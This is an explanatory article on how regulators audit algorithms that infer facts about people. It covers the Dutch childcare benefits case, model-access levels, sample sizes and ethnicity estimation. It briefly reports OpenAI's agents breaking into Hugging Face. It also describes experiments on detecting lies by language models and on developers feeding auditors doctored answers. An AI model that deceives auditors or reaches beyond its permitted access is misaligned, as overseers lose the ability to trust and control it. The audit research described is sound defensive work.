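# Audit access and technical expertise: what regulators need to remedy harms caused by algorithmic inference

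## What is an inference-based harm, and why can the person harmed rarely prove it?

Algorithmic inference is the use of statistical models to reach conclusions about people that those people never supplied. Lenders use it to estimate who will repay a loan, employers to rank applicants, tax offices to pick out claims that may be fraudulent, and advertisers to guess age or income. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from example data instead of following rules that a person wrote, has made the practice cheaper and extended it to data that once looked harmless. When someone is denied a loan or a benefit because of such a conclusion, data protection, discrimination or consumer credit law may entitle them to a remedy. To get it they need evidence, and the organisation that made the decision holds most of it. Remedies therefore depend heavily on regulators, who can often demand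 to see models and records but need staff who can understand them.

An *inference* is an uncertain conclusion that a model draws about a person from other data. A standard example is the American retailer Target, which could predict from changes in customers' shopping habits whether they were pregnant and when they were due, as the legal scholar Paul Ohm recalls in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. An *inference-based harm* is a loss, exclusion, exposure or unequal treatment that results from drawing or using an inference. Sometimes drawing the inference is enough to cause harm, as when a firm's employees learn of a pregnancy that the woman has told nobody about.

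Models often work through *proxies*, variables that stand in for others because the two are correlated, as a postcode can for ethnicity. A bank can delete ethnicity from its files and keep a good part of its effect. To find out whether that has happened takes an *audit*, a structured examination of an algorithmic system against a stated question or legal standard. One thing an audit can measure is the *fairness gap*, the absolute difference between two groups' average outcomes:

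fairness gap = | average outcome in group A − average outcome in group B |

When the outcome is a yes or a no, a group's average is the share of its members who got a yes. A gap of zero means that the groups fared equally on average. A large gap does not by itself make a system unlawful. Lawrence-Archer and Naik (2023), in *Does the law allow non data subjects to challenge algorithmic harms?*, explain that under British equality law, using a proxy is direct discrimination only if the proxy corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A looser proxy can at most produce indirect discrimination, and the defendant may justify the disadvantage as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

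### What one letter of refusal cannot reveal

Suppose that 1% of a population of 100,000, or 1,000 people, commit fraud, and that a model flags 80% of the fraudsters and 5% of everyone else. It flags 800 people correctly (80% of 1,000) and 4,950 wrongly (5% of 99,000), so about 86% of the 5,750 people flagged are innocent.

This happens because fraud is rare. Innocent people outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among fraudsters. If the same model ran on a population in which 10% commit fraud, it would flag 8,000 people correctly and 4,500 wrongly, and the innocent share of those flagged would fall to 36%. To estimate how many innocent people a deployment will flag, an investigator therefore needs both the vendor's error rates and the rate of fraud among the people to whom the organisation applied the model.

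One of the 4,950 gets a letter that stops her benefit or asks for receipts. She knows she is honest, but she doesn't know whether a model had any part in the letter. Even if she finds out that a model gave her a risk score of 0.8, her innocence does not refute the score, because if the scores are accurate, a fifth of the people who get 0.8 are honest. To show that most of the people the system flags are innocent, she would need the results of the checks on all of them, which the agency holds.

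She could not see a fairness gap either, because every letter would still read the same. Suppose 25,000 of the 100,000 belong to an ethnic minority, and the model flags 2,750 of them and 3,000 of the other 75,000. The rates are 11% and 4%, a gap of 7 percentage points, so members of the minority are nearly three times as likely to be flagged.

### The third party in the triangle

Privacy law has mostly tried to protect people by giving them control over their data. A company must ask before collecting it and must show it to them on request. *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) argues that machine learning has made this approach ineffective. Consent presupposes that a person can judge what her data will reveal, but she cannot if innocuous data yield sensitive conclusions in combination. Refusing to share does not protect her either, because a firm can train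 a model on other people's data, find a pattern, and apply it to her even if she was never in the dataset. Solow-Niederman calls the result "information that might be about you", which a law built around personal, identifiable information does little to regulate.

She proposes replacing the line between a person and the company that holds their data with a triangle. Its three corners are people, the organisations that collect data, and the organisations that process data to draw inferences. The collectors and processors depend on each other, while the person may deal only with the collector. Ohm illustrates the difference with two companies. Target had a direct relationship with its shoppers and gathered the data itself. Clearview AI scraped millions of photographs from Facebook, LinkedIn and Venmo to build a facial recognition service that it sold to police forces, and it had no connection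 with the people in the pictures.

Clearview gave the people in those pictures no chance to refuse consent. A right of access helps only a little more, because a person can send a request only to a company she has heard of. Any answer would cover the data about her, not the 5,750 cases that would show how the model behaves. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who have proposed a right to reasonable inferences, criticize data protection law for giving people rights over the data that go into a system but very few over the conclusions it produces.

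Some people fall outside the system of individual rights. Lawrence-Archer and Naik imagine a London police force that uses fully anonymised arrest statistics to decide where to send patrols. The patrols go to areas with many past arrests, which also have large ethnic minority populations, and the residents face more stops and searches. The tool processes no personal data, so the residents have nothing to request under data protection law. They could sue on other grounds, but Lawrence-Archer and Naik expect them to have great difficulty getting the evidence. A claimant who loses a discrimination case in the county court may also have to pay the other side's costs, which can run to tens or even hundreds of thousands of pounds.

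### How much can models infer?

All this assumes that the inferences are worth worrying about. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) argues that many privacy scholars have been too quick to believe the industry's claim that AI can infer "everything from everything". Some conclude from this claim that legal categories such as "sensitive data" have lost their point, a view the paper calls privacy nihilism and rejects. The paper attributes many impressive claims about AI inference to "conceptual overfitting", in which developers start from a complicated trait, take whatever data are convenient, and simplify the trait until the data appear to measure it. Software that scores a job applicant's "employability" from a video interview is open to this criticism.

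Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that inference undermines any rule based only on the type of data, and they want rules that also take into account who is sharing the information and for what purpose. Their argument changes the complaint of a person seeking a remedy, but an applicant who loses a job because of a meaningless score still has a complaint. She would have to show how the developers defined the trait and tested the score, and she has no access to either.

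Newer evidence partly supports both sides. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a language model to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They measured its performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of each category's members it found. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always giving the most common answer.

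A model can therefore still infer a good deal after people's statements about themselves are removed, and for gender and country, most of the signal was present in the first 5% of a history. The country figure should be discounted slightly because many Brazilians revealed their country by writing in Portuguese. The model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is well behind the best systems of 2026, and Zaman and Garimella note that stronger ones might recover more.

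The model's errors matter as much as its successes. It recognised only half of the 360 women as women, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It often took Nigerians and Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. When Zaman and Garimella read a sample of its explanations, they found that it associated technical questions with men, technical skill with the West, fluent English with the United States, and contemporary interests with youth. Income and voting preference were hard to infer even from Google and YouTube histories, which the researchers had for 212 of the Indian users. This is roughly what Engelmann and Nissenbaum would predict. A system that is right about most people can still be wrong about a female Nigerian engineer for reasons related to her gender, profession and nationality, and an average accuracy figure will not reveal this.

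### Five facts that a remedy needs

Whatever the legal route, someone who wants a harm of this kind put right has to establish roughly the following.

1. Someone drew an inference. The proof is in the model, its scores or its logs.
2. Someone used it. A score that sat unread in a database has refused nobody, so this takes records of how decisions came about, or testimony from the people who made them.
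3. The inference was wrong, or drawing or using it was unlawful. Error shows up only across many cases. Unlawfulness may be visible in the design.
4. It affected these people. That calls for a list, or at least a defensible estimate.
5. This organisation is responsible. Where a data broker, a model maker and a lender each had a part, no single firm may hold all the records.

The person harmed usually starts with only a suspicion that she was affected, and no evidence on the other four points. A regulator that can demand documents can start with those four points instead. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much a regulator can establish this way, and how quickly.

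### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Netherlands pays part of the cost of formal childcare through a benefit that goes to about 583,000 households. Toeslagen, the benefits arm of the tax administration, paid advances before checking claims and recovered the money if it found a claim wrong. From 2011 it focused increasingly on fraud. By 2019 newspapers and members of parliament were asking why it had treated so many parents as fraudsters without good reason. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros and spent years in serious financial trouble.

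The first warnings came from people who saw many cases at once and could notice what an individual parent could not. According to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax administration was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents had lost the benefit, nearly all of them of foreign origin.

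In April 2017, the Dutch data protection authority received a tip about the tax administration's use of nationality data. The authority's investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, adopted in July 2020, records that the administration replied in writing in July 2017 that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select them for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen, the administration's benefits office, did not concede until April 2019 that this was incorrect or incomplete. The authority had also requested papers that the administration had sent to the National Ombudsman for a separate inquiry, and these showed that the second nationalities were still in the benefits system.

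The authority demanded information and documents in writing four times and visited the offices twice, in April 2019 and January 2020. It questioned the director and current and former staff, and examined the systems directly. Its inspectors saw on screen the record of a person listed as both Dutch and Turkish.

Proof of the inference came from eight scorecards dated between March 2016 and April 2019. Toeslagen used a model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications to give every new application a risk score between 0 and 1. The model used several dozen indicators, including the distance between home and nursery and whether the applicant was Dutch. Each scorecard listed the indicators and their points. The May 2018 card gave 8 points to one value of the Dutch nationality indicator and −1 to the other. The director confirmed that not being Dutch raised the score, though never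 enough on its own to produce a high one.

Staff statements and internal papers showed that each month Toeslagen sent the 100 applications with the highest scores to case handlers for a manual check, which could delay payment and usually led to a request for documents. The handlers could not see which indicators had caused an application to be selected, so even a helpful official could not have told a parent why she had been picked.

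The authority could find the use of nationality unlawful without showing that the model had misjudged anyone. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, so an indicator for lawful residence would have served the purpose with less intrusion, and the distinction between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants was unnecessary. Because the distinction also put non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage without an objective justification, the authority found it discriminatory. It could reach this finding from the scorecard because nationality was listed there explicitly. If the model had used postcode as a proxy for nationality, the scorecards would not have settled the question, and the authority would have needed outcomes for whole groups to measure a fairness gap.

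Identifying who had suffered was the hardest part. Apart from using the model, Toeslagen had searched its databases by nationality when it looked for organised fraud. One search in 2014 covered everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013. An employee had deleted the monthly overviews of applications by nationality, citing data protection rules, and one result survived in a colleague's own files. Toeslagen had no documentation of the model's training before March 2016, so the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not independently confirm the administration's statement that the indicator dated from 2013. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision that imposed the fines, the authority could only estimate that probably hundreds of thousands of people, possibly more than a million, were affected to a greater or lesser degree. That estimate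 covers people whose data Toeslagen mishandled. The decision does not establish how many parents faced a check because of their nationality, or how many debts began that way.

Responsibility was easier to establish, because one public body had collected the data, run the model and acted on the scores, and the Minister of Finance was legally responsible for all of it. The minister disputed nothing, and in a letter to parliament the junior finance minister recalled endorsing the authority's conclusions when the report came out (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

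The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens imposed fines of €2.75 million: €750,000 for keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, €1 million for the indicator in the model and €1 million for using nationality in fraud searches. It raised the last two by one penalty category because of the discrimination. The decision is dated 25 November 2021, four years and seven months after the first tip. The authority blamed part of the delay on the false statements of 2017 and on a July 2019 request for information that was still unanswered in September after three extensions. Some of the delay had nothing to do with the tax administration. When the report appeared, the IT magazine Computable reported that, according to a spokesperson, a properly drafted sanction would need more time and the authority lacked the staff. The decision imposed only fines, so no parent received money from it.

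A second investigation, into the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), went faster. The FSV was a blacklist on which the tax administration recorded suspected and proven fraud from 2013 to 2020. Some of the childcare parents were on it (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022), but so were many other people. The authority announced its inquiry in March 2020, days after two news organisations published an internal document about the list. By July it had a copy of the whole database, taken from a backup made before the tax administration cleaned up the data. It also received about 25 sets of written answers and documents and interviewed the system's users and administrators.

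The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had access to the database and could count the people listed in it. Its report *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021) puts the number at 244,273 or more. Most did not know they were on the list, even when the tax administration wrote to them with questions because of an entry. The list included the output of fraud-detection algorithms alongside tips from the public. Some people were labelled fraudsters without a proper investigation, and staff often left a suspicion on record after an inquiry had cleared the person. Even with access to the database, it is hard to show that a particular official relied on a particular label, because the system kept no log of who had viewed, changed or exported an entry.

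The fine followed in April 2022, about 25 months after the start. *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), a notice on the website of the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's data protection authorities work together, breaks the €3.7 million down by six violations. The largest share, €1 million, was for having no legal basis for the list, and €750,000 was for incorrect and outdated entries. An early copy of the data surely helped, but so did a leaked document and the fact that the tax administration had already switched the system off. The shutdown also had a drawback. In later advice to the tax administration, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens observed that the administration had almost stopped using tips about possible tax evasion since 2020.

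## How much access to a model does an audit need?

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could read Toeslagen's scorecards because they were lists of indicators and points, with nationality among them. Few models are so easy to read. A model that scores loan applicants may consist of thousands of unlabeled learned numbers, and its owner may refuse to hand them over, citing trade secrets or customers' privacy. The regulator then has to decide how hard to press for *model access*, meaning how much of the model it gets to see, and that depends on what it is trying to find out. The model's answers are usually enough to measure a fairness gap if there are plenty of them, but they are almost no help in checking that the company has supplied the model's real answers.

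### What each level of access can answer

Many scoring models are neural networks, which pass a person's data through several layers of arithmetic. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called *activations*. The last layer produces a raw score, which the program compares with a threshold to produce a yes or no.

With *black-box* access, an auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. She can measure a fairness gap or an error rate, or change one entry on an application, such as the postcode, to see whether the decision changes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box auditing to crash-testing a car. These tests show what the model does, but not what its developers intended or how careful they were.

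Scores or probabilities show how close each decision was. An auditor with only a list of the applicants selected for checks could not have tested the Toeslagen director's claim that nationality alone never produced a high score.

A model's activations can show whether it has inferred a characteristic it was not given. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If a second program cannot tell from the activations whether a user seems conservative or liberal, that is good evidence that the chatbot does not treat the two differently. An auditor could look for traces of ethnicity in a credit model in the same way. Finding them would be less conclusive than not finding them, because a model can contain information that does not affect its decisions.

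The *weights* are the numbers the model learned in training. An auditor who has them can run the model herself, trace how it reached a particular refusal, and calculate which small changes to an input would make it fail. Auditors call this full access *white-box* and partial access to the internals *grey-box*. The source code shows which inputs the model takes, how its parts connect, and what goal the developers set for its training.

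A model's training goal can matter a great deal. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 Facebook's ranking of posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. This amplified emotional content, and the company's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook detected the problem only in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the training goal in 2017 could have asked the company to justify it.

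Training data and documentation help explain where a pattern came from and what the developers knew about it. They are most relevant to deciding who is responsible. They cannot replace the trained model, because developers can use the same data to train models that behave very differently. Cen and Alur therefore treat black-box access to the finished model as the minimum for a meaningful audit, with other material added when the question under audit requires it.

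The labels are not standard. Cen and Alur count source code as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it with documentation and training data as "outside-the-box" access. A regulator that orders a company to provide "white-box access" could get less than it expected, and would do better to list the items it needs. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), regulators typically get grey-box or white-box access, while outside researchers get only black-box access.

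### Why source code seldom reveals learned discrimination

Suppose a lender's program adds up points for income, years at the same address and postcode, and refuses anyone whose total is too low. The points are set during training, so a lender with no fairness gap could use the same few lines of code with different points.

The number of points a model deducts for a trait doesn't show by itself how much the model disadvantages a group, because that also depends on how common the trait is among the applicants in each group. Suppose a model takes 10 points off applicants from certain postcodes. If 60% of an ethnic minority and 10% of everyone else live there, the minority loses 6 points on average and everyone else loses 1, a gap of 5 points. If the two groups are equally likely to live there, the same code and weights produce no gap.

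*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithm audits, as saying that harmful discrimination may lie in the combination of an algorithm and its data. Investigators therefore have to run data through the system and examine the results. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reaches the same conclusion and argues that the law should require companies to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, so that others can experiment with it. The Dutch authority lacked such material for the early years of Toeslagen's model.

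Code is still useful when the suspected fault is something a person wrote, such as an explicit rule about nationality or a threshold that differs between regions. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests extending freedom of information laws to the code of public bodies for this reason, though it accepts that the code would reveal little in many cases.

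### The 2024 dispute over black-box audits

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI systems could, as far as the public knew, do little more than submit questions and read the answers. Casper and colleagues argued at the time that this was too little for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones will cause trouble. With such access, they also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. A developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations based on outputs alone also often misidentify the input that drove a decision.

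In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), an auditor who examines algorithms for companies and regulators accepted several of these points but denied that they were flaws. These audits use all the available historical decisions, so they show how a system treated actual people, and the auditor does not have to guess at inputs. On this view, an audit should establish whether a system is harming a group, and whoever repairs the system should find the cause.

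The two sides seem to have had different systems in mind. Casper and colleagues were writing largely about general-purpose AI, which takes open-ended inputs and can fail in ways nobody has thought to test. A benefits agency's fraud model processes the same form for everyone in a known population, and its past decisions contain most of what an investigator wants to know about harm. I think mathbabe's position holds up well for that kind of model, except on the question of causes.

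If a broker's data, a vendor's model and a lender's threshold each contributed to a loan refusal, someone has to work out which of them caused the harm before a court can order anyone to pay.

### An experiment on access, data and computing

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what access contributes when an auditor's other resources also vary. They simulated the auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor is allowed to see and learns to estimate what the auditor wants to know. They varied the depth of the probe's access to the model, the number of queries it got, and its number of parameters (adjustable numbers), which represents the auditor's computing capacity.

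For the fairness task they trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into yes and no. Each took five inputs, one of which recorded which of two groups a case belonged to, and learned from 5,000 artificial cases. To produce a wide range of fairness gaps, the researchers added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = prediction error + α × (gap in average predicted probability)²

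A positive α penalises a gap and a negative α rewards one. The researchers used 150 classifiers at each of 11 values of α between −0.8 and 0.8. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers, tuned it on 242 and tested it on 253. They measured each classifier's true gap on a separate sample of 10,000 cases.

The probe received the results of 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries, half from each group. At the lowest level of access, it received only the yes-or-no predictions. The next level added the raw score, and further levels added the activations of three hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Probes ranged from 500 to 200,000 parameters. The researchers ran every combination 64 times and recorded the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one.

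More queries cut this error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes of 10,000 parameters or more, and larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The 7-point gap in the earlier fraud example is 0.07 on this scale. An error of 0.10 would obscure that gap, but an improvement of 0.01 would seldom change an auditor's conclusion.

A fairness gap depends only on a model's outputs, so the auditor's main difficulty is having too few of them. Ordinary statistics shows how quickly that difficulty shrinks. If she samples n_A and n_B people from two groups, and the model flags shares p_A and p_B of them, the typical chance error in her estimate of the gap is

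√( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

With the fraud example's rates of 11% and 4%, sampling 50 people from each group gives a standard error of 5.2 percentage points, about three-quarters of the 7-point gap. Sampling 5,000 people from each group reduces the standard error to 0.5 points, and the auditor can do this without examining any of the model's hidden layers.

Computing capacity helped partly because of how the researchers built the probe. With 100 queries, the probe received 5,450 numbers, and the smallest versions had one unit per layer to process them. A regulator that knows each person's group and outcome can subtract one group's average outcome from the other's on a calculator.

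The classifiers were also far simpler than a commercial credit model. Their data described no real people, and every query came with a correct label for the person's group, which regulators often lack. No regulator has 1,155 similar models with known gaps to train a probe on, and Goyal and colleagues intend the framework for researchers in controlled conditions. The study did not test access to weights, training data or documentation, so the small benefit of access in this task is not a reason for regulators to stop demanding them. The ranking of data above internals probably applies to real systems, because it follows from the definition of a fairness gap, but the exact figures probably do not.

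### Are the answers real?

A company under investigation may have reason to give auditors better answers than its model produces. Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the answers come from the system in use. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning that firms can engineer their products to pass a known test.

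Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers to study this problem. In their set-up, the auditor asks about one person, and a dishonest developer returns the model's response for a similar person who got the opposite decision with roughly the same confidence. The researchers tested whether the probe could tell these responses from honest ones. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

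With only yes-or-no outputs, the probe scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Either answer is plausible for most people, so the probe would have had to learn the target model itself to notice anything wrong. Averaged over the different amounts of data and computing, access to the target model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer added 0.05. The first hidden layer is closest to the input and probably retains more traces of whose data went in. Together these gains bring the average to about 0.69, which might justify a closer investigation but would not prove that a company had cheated.

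Whether an auditor catches a cheating developer depends heavily on how careful the developer is. When the researchers had the developer simply pick the nearest person with the opposite decision, the substitutes had raw scores close to zero, and an auditor who could see the raw scores caught nearly all of them.

The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With the most data and full access, probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds, and more training data often lowered the score on unfamiliar kinds. A regulator should therefore be wary of a detection tool whose maker has tested it only on the kind of misconduct it was trained on.

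### What to ask for when a company refuses

Goyal and colleagues present their results as level curves, which join the combinations of resources that give equally good audits. Two resources have an *exchange rate* where an auditor can give up some of one, gain some of the other, and stay on the same curve. In the language-model task, thirty times as much data nearly made up for the lack of a hidden layer. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, and one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92.

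If a lender refuses to reveal its model's internals, a regulator that wants to measure a fairness gap can accept the refusal and ask for several thousand more decisions. If the lender offers the internals to make up for a limit of ten queries, the regulator should decline, because at 4 or 10 queries more access improved the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.02. If the regulator suspects that the lender is doctoring the answers, it has to look inside the model or get evidence of the decisions from another source, because more yes-or-no answers from the lender will not help.

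Companies have reason to fear disclosure, since even query access has allowed outsiders to reconstruct features of a model or extract its training data. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk. A company can let auditors run white-box tests through a remote interface that never releases the weights, or give them full access in a secure room on its premises. The law can also bind auditors to confidentiality, as it does financial auditors. Under another proposal, auditors would develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company would then run those tests on the real ones. This protects secrets well, but a regulator that distrusts the company would need some assurance that it had run the tests on the right model.

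The conditions on access can matter as much as the level of access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

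### Explaining decisions from past records

Sometimes a regulator cannot query the model. The company may have withdrawn it, or the law may give regulators access to datasets more readily than to the model or its source code, as the EU AI Act does. SHAP and LIME, the usual tools for explaining individual decisions, then fail because they need to alter a person's data and rerun the model, by default 500 times for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. Auditors often train a second model, called a mimic, to imitate the recorded decisions, and explain that model instead.

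Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, propose a method that needs only the records. It measures how much knowing one fact about a person improves a prediction of what the model decided:

C(x) ≈ F( Σ f_j(x_j) + G ), summed over the known features j

C(x) is the model's decision about person x, and f_j(x_j) is the contribution of that person's value for feature j, such as income. G is the prediction made without any information about the person, and F converts the total into a probability. While fitting the contributions, the program hides features at random, so the sum has to predict reasonably well from those that remain. The features with the largest contributions, positive or negative, are the most informative about the decision.

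Rawal and colleagues tried this on product listings that journalists at The Markup had collected from Amazon's website for a 2021 investigation. The journalists had used a mimic and found that Amazon ranked its own brands first. Rawal and colleagues trained several other mimics that were about as accurate, at 69% to 72%. All of them found that being an Amazon brand was the most important feature, but they disagreed about which features came next, so Amazon could have blamed any finding about those lesser features on the choice of mimic. The new method also found that brand mattered most, and showed that being sold by Amazon mattered too, which the mimics had not shown.

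Rule of Thumb also resists one form of cheating. The researchers built models that decided real cases by race or gender alone but did not discriminate on the artificial cases that SHAP and LIME generate. In all but one of ten experiments, SHAP and LIME ranked the true feature as the most important at most 5% of the time. Rule of Thumb did so more than 89% of the time in every experiment, and always in six of them. This trick doesn't work on Rule of Thumb because it never submits artificial cases, but falsified records would still distort its results.

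An investigator can test whether facts the model never received, such as ethnicity, predict its decisions. This is useful for finding proxies, but it doesn't show what caused the decisions. Ethnicity might predict a lender's refusals because the lender uses postcodes, or because it uses income and incomes differ between groups. Such evidence could support a claim of indirect discrimination without identifying what the lender should change. The method also adds up one contribution per feature, so it can miss a rule that applies only to a combination of features, such as being young and living in a particular district.

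Records have an advantage over access to the current model when an audit investigates past harm. Companies retrain their models, and Vadlamani and colleagues note that a system's behaviour can shift after deployment as its data and users change. Someone refused a loan two years ago needs evidence about the model the lender used then. If the lender has not kept that version, records of the model's decisions may be the best evidence left.

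## What data does an audit need, and what goes wrong when some is missing?

Records of old decisions are good evidence only if they contain enough to reconstruct what the system did, and to whom. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lender disadvantaged an ethnic minority over the past two years. For each applicant it needs:

- the application as the model received it, before anyone corrected or updated it
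- the model's score, and the threshold that applied that day
- the final decision, which can differ from the model's if staff may override it
- what happened afterwards, such as whether the borrower repaid
- the date, the version of the model and the settings it ran with
- the applicant's ethnic group

The regulator needs both the model's scores and the final decisions to find out where a gap between groups arose. If two groups have similar scores but different approval rates, the regulator should look first at the staff who can override the model.

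Data on later outcomes is always incomplete. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a benefits agency that checks only the people its model flags doesn't know how much fraud it missed. An auditor can still compare approval rates, but she can't tell how often the model was wrong about the people who were turned down.

Run settings usually matter little, but they can change a verdict that is close to the limit. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. In one comparison, 17 pass-or-fail verdicts were too close to the 5-point limit to settle with the sample used, and 6 of them changed with the settings. None of the 43 clearer verdicts changed.

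The ethnic group is the hardest item to get, because the lender often has no record of it.

### How many records are enough?

Suppose the lender approves 60% of one group and 55% of another. A sample can miss this gap by chance, or show a gap where there is none. Auditors commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, which statisticians call 80% *power*. The number of people needed from each group is then roughly

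n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (p_A − p_B)²

where p_A and p_B are the approval rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.60 and 0.55, n is about 1,530. The gap is squared in the formula, so detecting one half as large takes about four times as many people.

Extra records from a large group only partly make up for a shortage in a small one. If the small group is the one with the 55% approval rate, the auditor needs records for about 780 of its members, even with unlimited records for everyone else.

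An auditor needs far more data to detect gaps in error rates, because each rate is calculated from only some of the people. If a fraud model catches 60% of the fraudsters in one group and 55% in another, the auditor needs 1,530 fraudsters from each group to detect that gap. If 1% of people commit fraud, that means records on 153,000 people per group.

*KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' medical risks, shows that real datasets can fall far short of the size an audit needs. In its simulations, 8,000 patients per group gave a 73% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in error rates. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark had that many. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and there were only 30 uninsured Black patients. An audit that finds no significant gap between groups this small gives almost no assurance that the model's error rates are similar across them.

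### What wrong labels do to a gap

All this assumes that the auditor knows who belongs to which group. Suppose instead that she has estimated it, and that 80% of her minority labels and 90% of her majority labels are right. The lender really approves 55% of the minority and 60% of the majority. Among the people she labels as minority, the approval rate is

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 60% = 56%

and among those she labels as majority it is

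0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 55% = 59.5%

The 5-point gap now looks like 3.5 points. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive the general rule, which is that the gap shrinks in proportion to the sum of the two error rates:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of wrong labels in A − share of wrong labels in B)

To detect a gap of 3.5 points, she needs about 3,120 people per group, roughly twice the original 1,530. With only 1,530, her chance of finding the gap falls from 80% to about 50%. If she knows the error rates, she can divide 3.5 by 0.7 to recover the true figure, but the division also enlarges the chance error, so it doesn't reduce the number of records she needs.

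The rule holds only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome. Mislabelled minority applicants must be as likely to get a loan as correctly labelled ones, which is often untrue with the usual way of estimating ethnicity.

### Estimating ethnicity from a name and an address

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts for where the person lives:

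P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / (the same product, summed over all groups)

Suppose an applicant has a surname whose bearers are 40% Black and 60% White. She lives in a district that is home to 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.005% of its White population. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008 for Black and 0.60 × 0.005 = 0.003 for White, so the probability that she is Black is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.003), or 73%. If she moves to a suburb that is home to 0.002% of the Black population and 0.02% of the White population, the probability drops to 6%.

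American regulators came to rely on this method because the law generally bars lenders from recording race, except for mortgages. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) recount in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that regulators used it in a series of car-loan cases beginning with Ally Bank in 2013, and that critics disputed whether such estimates could support penalties. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering similar tests.

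Xin and colleagues tested a version of the method that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Of the people it labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, and of those it labelled White, 86.1% were White. These figures are not far from the 80% and 90% in the example above, but the method also labelled 32% of the Black voters White.

The errors also follow a pattern. *STRATA* (2025) cites evidence that BISG often labels members of minorities White if they live in affluent neighbourhoods. These are probably the minority applicants a lender is most likely to approve. Counting them as White leaves a poorer group under the minority label, which can make a gap between the groups look larger than it is.

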